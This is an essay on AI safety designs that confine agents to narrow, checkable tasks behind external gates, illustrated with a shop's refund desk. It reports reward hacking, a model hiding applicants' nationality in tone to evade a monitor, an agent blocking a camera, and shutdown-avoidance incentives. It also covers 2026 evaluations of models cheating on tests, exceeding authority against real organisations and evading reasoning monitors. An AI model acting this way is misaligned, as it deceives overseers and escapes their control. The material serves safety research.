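# Narrow AI agents under external control as an alternative to open-ended agents

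## What is proposed, and as an alternative to what?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, to reach a goal. Most of today's agents consist of a large language model (a program that learned to produce text from an enormous number of examples) and ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions. Several researchers want the benefits of such systems without giving any of them a broad goal to pursue for months. In their designs, people split a large job into small tasks whose results someone can check, give each task to a model for a short time, and put a barrier between the model and the world that blocks any action the rules don't allow.

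Proponents offer narrow, externally controlled agents as an alternative to one highly capable agent that receives a broad goal and decides for itself how to achieve it. The industry is heading roughly towards the latter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as focused on generalist agents, which would plan and act on their own across almost every task that people perform. The group, mostly based at the Mila institute in Montreal, considers this dangerous. Most of the other writers discussed below agree, but they differ on how capable the models should be allowed to be and on what exactly should be limited.

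### Agents and open-ended goals

Agency comes in degrees, and Bengio and colleagues break it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means ranking some outcomes above others, as a chess program ranks a win above a loss. Intelligence covers knowledge and the capacity to reason with it. In their analysis, an AI system threatens human control only when it has all three, so removing any one removes most of the risk. The proposals below differ in which of these they reduce and by how much.

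Goals are the easiest of the three to add. After its initial training on text, a language model has no goal in this sense, since it only models what people would write. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions and earn good ratings, which makes it somewhat goal-directed. Even without that step, a programmer can write a goal into the model's input, ask what someone with that goal would do next, and have software carry out the answer. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

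A goal is open-ended when it has no fixed end point, no budget and no limit on methods. An open-ended agent has such a goal and plans for itself how to pursue it. "Win this game of chess" has an end point because the game ends, but "keep customers satisfied" does not. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment to which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was the main contributor, contains a good test for telling the two kinds of goal apart. The test is whether more effort always brings more success. If someone asks for one pink car, a system that paints one and stops has done the job. A system that tries to get the highest possible car-painting score has a reason to keep going after finishing the first car.

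Open-ended goals worry researchers because a few intermediate aims help with nearly all of them. An agent can't pursue its goal after being switched off, and it can achieve more with extra money, computing power and control over its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect self-preservation to emerge in capable general agents as a means to other ends, without any malice. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) accepts this argument but limits it to agents whose final goals have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future. High intelligence alone, he writes, does not produce these intermediate aims. If he is right, a designer can keep the intelligence and change the goals. Most of the proposals below depend on something like this being true.

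### A refund desk, built two ways

An online shop for household goods might receive a few hundred refund requests a day. The owner could handle them with an open-ended agent by giving a model access to the mailbox, order records and payment account, and instructing it to "keep customers satisfied". The agent would read the complaints, decide what to pay and choose its own methods. It might pay every claim in full, since refunds please people. It might also send vouchers to customers who never complained, rewrite the returns page, press the courier for better service, or stop sending the satisfaction survey to anyone who sounds angry. Some of these are good ideas, but nothing in the instruction separates them from the bad ones, and the agent would never finish the task.

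The other design gives the agent a narrower question, which is whether a claim qualifies under the shop's written rule. Suppose the rule grants a full refund for goods that arrived damaged, provided the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. Applying that rule is a well-grounded goal, meaning one stated in terms that people can observe and check where the system works. The records show the delivery date and a photograph shows the damage, but neither shows customer satisfaction. The owner can then set a bounded task, meaning a task with a stated result, a limit on time and resources, and a test of completion. The result is one of three words (pay, decline or refer) with a reason. The limit is two minutes and access to a single order. An employee can test the answer by looking at the same order and photograph and checking whether it follows from the rule.

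The next step, decomposition, divides the job among sessions, each a single run of a model on a single task. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, hands out the tasks and combines the results. It starts one session to find the order number and the complaint in the customer's message. Other sessions check whether the photograph shows damage, apply the rule and write the reply. When a session ends, the system erases its working memory, and only what the orchestrator passes on survives.

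None of these sessions can pay anyone. The session that applies the rule can only propose a payment, and the proposal goes to a gate, a component outside the model that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. The shop's gate is a short program that refuses any payment larger than the price of the order and any second payment on the same order. It also stops all payments once the day's total reaches $5,000. Any payment above $200 waits for an employee. The gate also compares each claim with the claims on which the shop tested the system. A claim unlike those is out-of-distribution, for example because it is in a language nobody tested or concerns a product the shop began selling last week. As a fallback, such claims go to the same employee.

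The parts depend on each other. Without the small tasks, the agent still has a boundless goal, and so a reason to look for payments the gate happens to allow. One session that misreads a price can empty the account if there is no gate, even when its task is small. Dividing the work without a goal that someone can check just produces many answers that nobody can grade. Customer satisfaction remains the goal of the owner, who reads the monthly figures and decides whether 30 days should become 60. The owner also has to write the rule, which the open-ended agent never required.

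Hardly any of the published proposals contains this whole design. Their authors started from different fears and put the limits in different places.

### Limits on the order and limits on the role

In Yudkowsky's version, a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the versatility of a person or more) carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Arbital calls this system a "genie", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. One advantage of a genie is that it can ask its user what an ambiguous order means, if it notices the ambiguity. It also needs only as much power as the task requires, so its builders can try to hold it to that level. And describing one task safely, even one like curing cancer without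 killing patients, should be easier than describing everything that people value.

The entry is not optimistic about this. Building a genie instead of a sovereign might change the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie also adds a danger, because whoever gives the orders has great power, and the temptation that comes with it, for as long as the system runs. Yudkowsky would rather people think through the sovereign first, because those who start from limited tasks tend to dismiss problems too early.

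For this comparison, the most important feature of a task-directed AGI is that the limit has to hold inside the system itself. The refund shop would own one powerful system, order it to settle today's claims and stop, and depend on it to attempt no more than that and to avoid large side effects. The open problems listed in the entry are therefore about the system's internals: how to make it optimise mildly, prefer low-impact methods and choose well what to ask about. The definition of a task-directed AGI includes neither a gate nor a division of labour.

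Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* between 2016 and 2018, mostly in response to people who pictured advanced AI as a single rational agent. He proposed picturing it instead as a growing set of services. In what he called Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of systems can together do any task, including developing new services. General intelligence is a property of the collection as a whole. Agents are still among the services a customer can order.

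Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation service takes in a text, puts out a translation, and then stops. Knowing psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, perhaps better than any human does, would improve its translations, but it would still use that knowledge only to translate. Developers strengthen this focus when they optimise the service for quality and efficiency, because any computation it spent on acquiring resources or protecting itself would be wasted. Drexler also separates learning from performing. People do both at once, but a released version of an AI system can be fixed software that doesn't learn while in use, so its developers can test exactly what they will deploy.

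Drexler concedes in the report that gaining resources and outlasting rivals, aims that would be useless to a translation service, would come naturally to the companies and governments that use such services. His model removes the desire for power from the AI component but not from the rest of the world. He therefore expects "ample risks" from people who misuse the services or use them to build dangerous agents anyway.

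The open agency model, which Drexler set out in 2023 after large language models had arrived, is more definite about how the components fit together. Suppose the shop wants a new returns policy, which is a larger job than a single refund. Several models draft policies in response to a prompt. Other models, chosen for their independence, look for weaknesses in the drafts, such as openings for fraud or overlooked costs. The owner uses these criticisms to pick a policy. Task-oriented agents then put it into practice in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors compare the results with the plan and call for revisions. Drexler has bigger projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He sees nothing wrong with using a single agent for tasks that require a series of fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game.

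A plan in this arrangement has to be written down because another component must act on it. That makes it easier to inspect than a plan inside a single agent, and Drexler suggests rejecting any plan that comes with a poor explanation. He also addresses what he calls a natural misconception, noting that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Assigning roles does not determine how capable the systems in them may be, and a single enormous model could fill every role. The refund session might run on a model that could design an aircraft, even though the shop never uses it for that.

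Readers of the essay objected that a developer can also set a deadline and a budget for a single agent. That is true, and to that extent Drexler's contrast between agents and agencies is too sharp. But dividing the roles also means that somebody other than the agent does the planning, checking and stopping. Another part of the 2023 argument is now dated. Drexler relied on the fact that the most impressive systems of the day were language models and that these "are not agents that seek goals". Two years later, Bengio and colleagues described an industry that trains the same kind of model to pursue goals.

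In a partial reply, his most recent synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, grants that models can represent goals and behave in goal-directed ways, but treats these as abilities that they apply to tasks. Training rewards models for performing tasks well, not for surviving, so he sees no reason why a long-term goal would organise the rest of their behaviour. He still lists deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its makers' aims) and reward hacking (high scores by unintended means) among the real risks, as problems for engineers and governments to manage.

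Drexler also claims more in the synthesis than he did in 2019, when he wrote that systems for bounded tasks "need not be" agents with open-ended goals. He now makes the much stronger, and disputed, claim that bounded tasks "don't engender" aims like self-preservation. He allows superintelligent ability in every role, including planning and oversight. He also no longer needs any particular component to be trustworthy, because competitors, critics and monitors with opposed roles are supposed to make the whole system reliable even when parts of it are not. This version relies more on the system's structure, and less on the model, than any of the others.

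A more concrete scheme took shape in 2023 in comments on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum. Gerald Monroe, one of its advocates, describes its core as dividing the work into subtasks and validating each one, with thousands of temporary instances instead of one model that does everything. Before each session runs, a checker confirms that the input resembles the data on which the developers measured the model's reliability. The session then computes an output and loses its memory. Inputs and outputs are human-readable. How low the measured failure rate must be depends on the stakes.

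The proposal is inspired by how large internet companies build software from small "stateless" programs, which keep nothing from one request to the next because accumulated memory causes faults. Commenters also suggested using models with different training histories in successive sessions, which would make it harder for any of them to carry a plan forward. Developers could mix real jobs with test jobs that look the same, they added. For cases where stopping is not an option, as with a surgical robot halfway through an operation, they suggested physical interlocks to ensure that the machine could harm at most one patient.

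Drexler's essay relies on criticism and competition among the parts, and does not call for erasing memory or checking inputs. The commenters rely instead on each session having too little information, for too short a time, to do anything but its job. Both Drexler and the commenters would accept a superintelligent model. The scheme does not necessarily imply cautious politics, since Monroe wants to build powerful and reliable AI as fast as feasible and use it against any AI that gets out of control.

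### Limits on the model

The proposals described so far limit the model's capabilities little or not at all. Other researchers doubt that any arrangement of roles would keep a sufficiently capable system under control, and want to limit what it can do.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, supposes that nobody manages to slow AI development or learns in time how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. It defines two thresholds in the space of possible abilities. A system past the lower threshold has a combination of abilities that could deliver a good part of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, while one past the upper threshold has a combination that would allow it to have unlimited effects that nobody could interrupt. The hope is that there is room between the thresholds for systems that are very strong in some fields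 and weak in others.

Whether a system belongs there depends on a specification with four entries. Its developers must state how far the system's effects can go and whether people can stop them in time, both within the domain where it works and everywhere else. For the refund desk, the entries might look like this.

| | How far can the effects go? | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain (refund payments) | No payment exceeds the price of the order, and the day's total cannot pass $5,000 | Money leaves the account at midnight, and an employee can cancel any payment until then |
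| Outside the domain (everything else) | The system can send one reply to the customer who wrote, and nothing to anyone else | The owner can shut the system down, but cannot recall a reply |

A system counts as Bounded AI if the four entries in the table are enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. The entries also trade off against each other. For example, nobody can recall a reply, so the limit on who receives one has to be strict. The proposal calls for tighter bounds outside the domain than inside it, since developers have less control there. It also calls for better means of interruption wherever effects are large or hard to predict. Developers must understand the domain well enough to fill in the table honestly. The proposal rules out AI safety research as a domain for this reason, though some well-checked subtasks might qualify.

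The weak point is the assumption that there is room between the thresholds. For many valuable jobs, the useful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones. The proposal names self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy among them. Its evidence that an AI can have some abilities without others includes the language models of early 2025, one of which could answer doctoral-level questions but failed to play perfect noughts and crosses. That unevenness was accidental and, as the proposal concedes, may not last. AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example because a system trained on proteins has no occasion to learn about politics or persuasion. It shows that great ability can be narrow, but because AlphaFold does not carry out actions, it leaves open whether a useful agent can be narrow in the same way.

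Bengio and colleagues discuss that case in a short passage on narrow agents. Developers could train a system only on data for one task, or distil it from a general model by training a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's behaviour on that task. They could then confine its actions to the same field, so that a driving system operates only a car and a laboratory system only its robot. Bengio and colleagues write that such an agent "might be operated safely" if the limits on its capabilities make the chance of losing control small enough, but they warn that several narrow agents could collude.

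They would also add a much more ambitious gate than the refund shop's. It is another AI, which estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This AI must be at least as capable as the system it guards, or that system could find a way around it. The shop's gate needs no intelligence because it only compares numbers, such as a $900 refund with a $200 limit, but it can't detect that an ordinary refund is part of a fraud.

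The proposals differ in whether they limit only the system's role or also the model itself. A shop that limits only the role gives refund claims to a general model and relies on the session, the gate and the people around them for safety. If the shop limits the model too, it trains a small one on refund claims. That model could not write malicious software, but it may also misread a claim that the general model would have understood. Drexler had argued against giving up that understanding, because a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow task. This is true of translation, but it is harder to be sure of for a system that acts, because knowledge that helps with the task may also help the system get around the gate.

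| Version | What people limit | How capable the model may be | What stands outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-directed AGI, in Arbital | Each order | General, if possible no stronger than the task requires | The user, who gives orders and answers questions |
| Comprehensive AI Services, from Drexler | The task, time and resources of each service | Superintelligent | A separate process that develops, tests and monitors services |
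| Open agency model, from Drexler | Roles, schedules and budgets | Any level, in any role | Critics, monitors and the people who choose among plans |
| Stateless sessions, as Monroe and others describe them | Memory, duration and inputs | Any level | An input check and validation of each result |
| Bounded AI, in *Bounded AI might be viable* | Abilities, and the reach of effects | High in some fields, low in others | Operators who can interrupt the system |
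| Narrow agents, from Bengio and colleagues | Knowledge and available actions | Narrow | A guard model that estimates harm |

### Neighbouring designs

These proposals differ from AI that only answers questions, also called oracle or tool AI. The main proposal of Bengio and colleagues, "Scientist AI", only answers questions. It receives a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. It has no lasting goals and does nothing except compute. In the refund shop, it might give a clerk a 94% probability that a claim is valid, and the clerk would decide whether to pay. The bounded design pays valid small claims without a clerk, which accounts for most of its commercial appeal and is why it needs a gate.

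The distinction between a narrow agent and a system that only answers questions is not sharp. Arbital counts oracles as one variety of task-directed AGI. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. The session that applies the refund rule also only answers a question when considered by itself, but the refund desk as a whole is an agent because software acts on the answer.

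The other alternative is a general agent with good values. Its developers focus on training it to understand what people care about and to act accordingly even when nobody is checking. A shop could tell such an agent to "keep customers satisfied" and trust it not to tamper with the survey. Proponents of bounded tasks don't object to this kind of training. Drexler expects imperfect alignment methods to work better inside an open agency, where a failure does less damage. The disagreement is over what happens when the training has gone slightly wrong. The bounded design keeps a check outside the model to catch the error, which a well-trained general agent lacks on its own.

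A discussion below the Arbital entry shows how one design can become the other. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that a genie needs a person for every medium-term and long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He suggested a variant that predicts which order its user would give and acts on the prediction, consulting the user only occasionally. He thought the resulting mistakes would mostly be harmless, since even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they would not order their own deaths. Yudkowsky was not convinced that the dangerous failures would all be failures of prediction. He thought it more likely than not that a system that decides for itself what is good in the long run is much harder to build than one that takes orders and keeps its impact low.

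Christiano's complaint also applies to the refund shop. Writing rules takes the owner's time, and the system will have seen enough of the owner's decisions to guess the next one. If the system guesses what the rule should be each month and the owner mostly accepts its guesses, the shop is close to returning to an agent that chooses how to keep customers satisfied.

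## Does a small goal keep a system from seeking power?

Drexler's claim that bounded tasks don't lead to aims like self-preservation rests on an argument about incentives. Power, meaning money, computing resources, access or the ability to stay switched on, is useful mainly to an agent with a large or lasting goal. A bounded task ends soon, and its payoff is limited. For example, a system can settle a refund claim only once. A system that pursues only such a task therefore gains little from power and won't go to much trouble to get it.

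How far this reassures anyone depends on how little "little" is, and simple arithmetic gives a rough answer.

### When interference pays

Let V be the value to the system of finishing the task, q the chance that someone stops it first, and c the value it would give up to prevent the stop. If the system doesn't interfere, its expected value is (1 − q)V. If it prevents the stop, it gets V − c. Interfering is better for the system when V − c > (1 − q)V, which simplifies to qV > c.

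V and c are measured in units of the system's own goal, not the shop's dollars. For a session that applies the refund rule, count one correct decision as 1, and suppose an employee halts one session in 10,000. Then qV is 0.0001, and interfering is worthwhile only if c is less than a ten-thousandth of a correct decision. Suppose the open-ended agent expects to handle 100,000 claims over the coming year, values each at 1, and faces a 20% chance that the owner will replace it tomorrow. Its qV is 20,000, which is 200 million times as much, so it could sensibly spend a month of its working time on avoiding replacement.

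Short sessions reduce both q and V, because there is less time in which someone could stop the run and less unfinished work to lose. If an agent earns its payoff steadily and faces the same small risk of a stop every day, its expected loss grows roughly with the square of the length of the run. At one unit of payoff a day and a daily risk of 0.1%, the expected loss is about 0.05 units for a ten-day run and about 5 for a hundred-day run. Capping the payoff keeps V down even when a session overruns, since a second decision on the same claim earns nothing. If the designers also penalize side effects, subtracting an amount s for whatever the system's interference would change outside the task, the condition becomes qV > c + s.

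None of this reduces the incentive to zero. As long as people can stop the system, q is positive, and V has to be positive or the system has no reason to do the task. But c can be tiny. For example, if the stop depends on a setting the session can edit, the session can prevent it with one command. Small incentives also recur. A shop with 300 claims a day and four sessions per claim runs about 440,000 sessions a year, so if interference is worthwhile in only one session in 100,000, it is still worthwhile about four times a year.

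Tight time limits can even make things worse, because reaching the limit also stops the agent. A blurred photograph might take three minutes to assess when the limit is two. If that makes the chance of running out of time 60%, qV rises from 0.0001 to 0.6, and the agent would now benefit from getting more time. Short sessions also weaken deterrence. An agent that expects to run for years has a lot to lose if its owner catches it breaking a rule, but one whose session ends in two minutes loses nothing from a penalty tomorrow, unless it was trained to care about that penalty.

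Penalising side effects requires a definition of a side effect. Arbital lists this as an open problem under the name "low impact". A penalty based on the number of altered files, for example, would be very small for a session that altered only the file containing its time limit. Yudkowsky thinks a usable rule may still be far easier to specify than everything people value. The system would avoid needless effects of any kind and report the large ones it expected, so that a person could check them. But he warns that a powerful enough system following a naive version of the rule would rearrange the whole universe to minimise "impact". In the same discussion, Christiano saw little hope of stating such a rule without making the system predict what its user would call a harm. If he is right, the penalty brings back some of the difficulty that the small task was meant to avoid.

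### Never quite certain

Capping a system's payoff does not limit the effort it will put in. Suppose a system assigns a value of 1 to a world in which one particular car is pink, and 0 to any other. Its expected payoff is then the probability that the car is pink. After painting the car, it is 99% sure. It could raise that probability slightly by looking again, installing a second camera, having the paint analysed, or guarding the car against vandals, but none of these would raise it to 100%. If effort doesn't reduce its payoff, the system never has a reason to stop, even though its goal concerns only one car.

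In theory, penalizing effort solves this. Suppose each check halves the remaining doubt and carries a penalty of 0.1% of the car's value. The first three checks are worth 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125%, so the system makes them. A fourth would be worth about 0.06%, so it stops. But the penalty has to cover everything the system might use. If the system can borrow computing time from another department without a penalty, it has no reason to limit how much it borrows.

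Arbital's open problem of mild optimisation is how to build a system that doesn't try that hard to achieve its goal. Having the system accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success wouldn't be enough, because a plan that begins by taking over a paint factory would also meet that threshold, and the rule doesn't make the system choose a more modest plan instead.

Drexler's 2019 report instead relies on strong optimisation. He assumes an objective bounded in time, space and scope, and a value function that also penalises resource use and effects outside the task. Taking over the factory uses far more resources than painting the car, so the harder such a system optimises, the less likely it is to take over the factory. He also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite it to show that a superintelligent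 system might have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that it equally allows a superintelligent system whose goal has a deadline and a limit on resources, and for which acquiring power has no value.

This is a good answer to the certainty problem if the list of charges is complete, but a strong optimiser will also make the most of anything the designers left off. If the shop charges a session for computing time but not for opening other customers' records, a better optimiser will open more of those records whenever that improves its decisions. So either the designers have to foresee everything the system could use, or something outside the system has to enforce the limit.

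### The goal that training leaves behind

The arithmetic so far assumes that the system wants what its designers assigned. But developers can't simply install a goal in a neural network. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Drexler stresses that reward is therefore a way to adjust the system, and that the finished system need not seek it. This removes one reason to expect a model to want ever more reward, but it also means that nobody can infer the model's goal from the reward.

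Suppose the shop trains a model by rewarding decisions that employees accept. The model might learn to apply the refund rule, or it might learn to write explanations that employees find convincing, which earns the same reward as long as the employees check carefully. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes a related experiment. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model on assumptions about what its users, its developers and the grading program each preferred, then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

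If training leaves a model with a lasting goal, keeping its sessions short doesn't shrink that goal. If the goal concerned the outcomes of refund claims in general, V would include the payoffs from thousands of sessions, even if each session lasted two minutes. Erasing the model's memory would raise c by making the goal harder to pursue, but it wouldn't reduce V.

General ability lowers c. A general model confined to refund claims keeps its other skills, such as finding security flaws, so it has more and easier ways to prevent a stop. Language models can also act out many characters, including ones whose aims are unrelated to the task. Interference would be much harder for a small model trained only on refund claims, which is the case for limiting the model as well as its role.

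### Training a system to look one step ahead

Developers can also try to keep goals short-sighted during training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this developed at Google DeepMind, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, none of which would earn the high score by itself.

The refund desk is vulnerable to this kind of hack. One session describes the photograph and another applies the rule to the description. If the shop trains both on the final customer rating, the session that describes photographs will learn that calling a scratch a "deep crack" leads to a refund, a happy customer and a high rating. Its task is small and lasts a minute, but its training rewards it for influencing what happens later.

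Ordinary RL trains a system to choose actions that maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards expected at later steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts them. MONA drops every term after r₁ and adds an approval term, a₁, so the system maximises r₁ + a₁. The approval term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the consequences. For example, an employee might approve a description because it is clear and mentions the right details. The eventual customer rating never reaches the session that wrote the description.

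A system trained this way can still take part in long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, while an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all of them. In terms of the inequality, later steps add nothing to V. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer with its current step.

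Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings. Both kinds used the same rewards and differed only in whether earlier steps got credit for later rewards.

In the programming test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The setting was somewhat contrived, since the researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

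The loan test is similar to the refund desk. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more harshly than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary RL model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about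 as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

In one run, the researchers got a sign wrong and accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. So the monitor hadn't caused the concealment, and removing a monitor would not necessarily prevent it.

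The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The longer the horizon over which the agent optimised, the more likely it was to learn to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the overseer's approval. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the agent did the job without cheating.

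The basis for the overseer's approval matters more. In another version of the loan test, the researchers let a frozen model finish the job and used the result as the approval. The hack came back because the model being trained learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen one. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible in advance. This means the shop can't grade each session by whether the customer later complained, though that would be convenient.

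MONA reduces performance, almost by definition, because it gives up any strategy that works for reasons the overseer can't see. The researchers' example is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would not have approved it. When the reward is imperfect, the loss may be only apparent, as in the programming test, where the extra reward came from trivial test cases and was not worth keeping.

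The method also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming test, a model could write code that listed the expected answers, and MONA would not discourage it. The designers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which is easy for a description of one photograph but hard for a day's work on a large program. MONA also cannot guarantee that a model has no unwanted long-term aims from earlier training, since it only avoids rewarding them.

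*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer is a trained program, as it would usually have to be in practice. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers that estimate whether a move belongs to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The first two rows below come from data that the MONA team released, and the last comes from Heath's best run.

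| Training in Camera Dropbox | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might recover the lost performance or bring the hack back. At present, the clean result depends on an overseer that knows the right answer, and no shop has such an overseer.

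Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because they expected developers to notice and correct most reward hacking. Models have changed a good deal since then.

### Limited tasks in 2026

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. On METR's standard set-up, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated, though the post doesn't give the rate. METR also estimates the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as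 success, but METR considers neither number reliable.

These tasks resembled bounded tasks in having definite results and explicit rules, yet the model broke the rules to complete them. The inequality explains this if q is the chance of failing by permitted means. An agent that can probably finish a refund session honestly gains almost nothing by cheating. When a task is so hard that honest work will almost certainly fail, q is close to 1 and cheating is worth nearly all of V, however small the goal. Rogero's compilation includes results consistent with this. In one benchmark, models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder variants, and METR found something similar in 2026.

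Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. It cheated just as often when asked not to, and in 95% of attempts when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. In METR's tests of February and March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. These high rates come from particular tasks and are weak evidence about ordinary use. In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce also found frequent misbehaviour, such as overstating success, but rated only about 2% as severe. Whether more capable models cheat more often is unsettled. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally do, with exceptions for one company's models in each, and a third in which they cheat less.

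METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly overtly and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported related incidents, which suggests that the monitoring would catch worse ones too. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. METR also believes that task and prompt wording can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

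In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested behaviour that is closer to seeking power than cheating on a programming test is. In simulations, OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by compromising software that the target relies on.

A month earlier, AISI had disclosed a similar case outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI concluded that the case reflects what MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) calls "a shift in the risk landscape", since harm can come from agents that exceed their authority as well as from people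 who misuse them. The programmer and writer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters. He has a point, and anyone proposing bounded tasks would have restricted those agents' internet access. But the need for that restriction means that a limited assignment was not enough by itself.

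According to Rogero, the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. That goal was modest, yet they sought access to other people's computers to reach it. This suggests that the argument from bounded goals is better at ruling out lasting ambitions than drastic methods, since a system with no use for long-term power may still have a use for someone's password during its current task.

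OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That is compatible with AISI's result, since a model can improve on average and get worse at one kind of task. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to it that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly in tests where it had instructed them to try.

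## How is a large task cut into small ones, and what does the cutting cost?

The refund desk was easy to divide because its owner already knew the steps, but most jobs do not come already divided into steps. If the owner asks how much the shop overpaid on last year's 100,000 refund claims, somebody has to split that question into pieces that a model can finish in two minutes and someone else can check.

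The orchestrator writes a specification for each subtask. The specification lists the inputs (one claim, its photograph, the order record and the refund rule), the form of the output (pay, decline or refer, with an amount) and the limits on time and access. It leaves out anything the session doesn't need, such as the customer's name or the amount the shop paid. Separate sessions then do the subtasks. If one subtask needs another's result, the orchestrator waits for that result and copies it into the next specification. A program rejects any output that has the wrong form or an amount above the price of the order, a second session may repeat the work, and an employee checks a sample. Finally, the orchestrator combines the accepted results, in this case by comparing each correct amount with what the shop paid and adding up the differences.

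The research organisation Ought studied this way of working in the late 2010s under the name factored cognition. In its early experiments, people took the place of the models, and each participant spent a few minutes on one piece of a problem while seeing little of the rest. Ought later promoted process supervision, in which developers judge each step of a system's work instead of only the outcome. MONA's approval term is a related idea.

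### Small errors in long chains

If a job is divided into s steps that must all be correct, and each is correct with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pˢ. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. This matters a great deal when each step builds on the one before, but hardly at all in the refund audit, where one misjudged claim doesn't affect the other 99,999.

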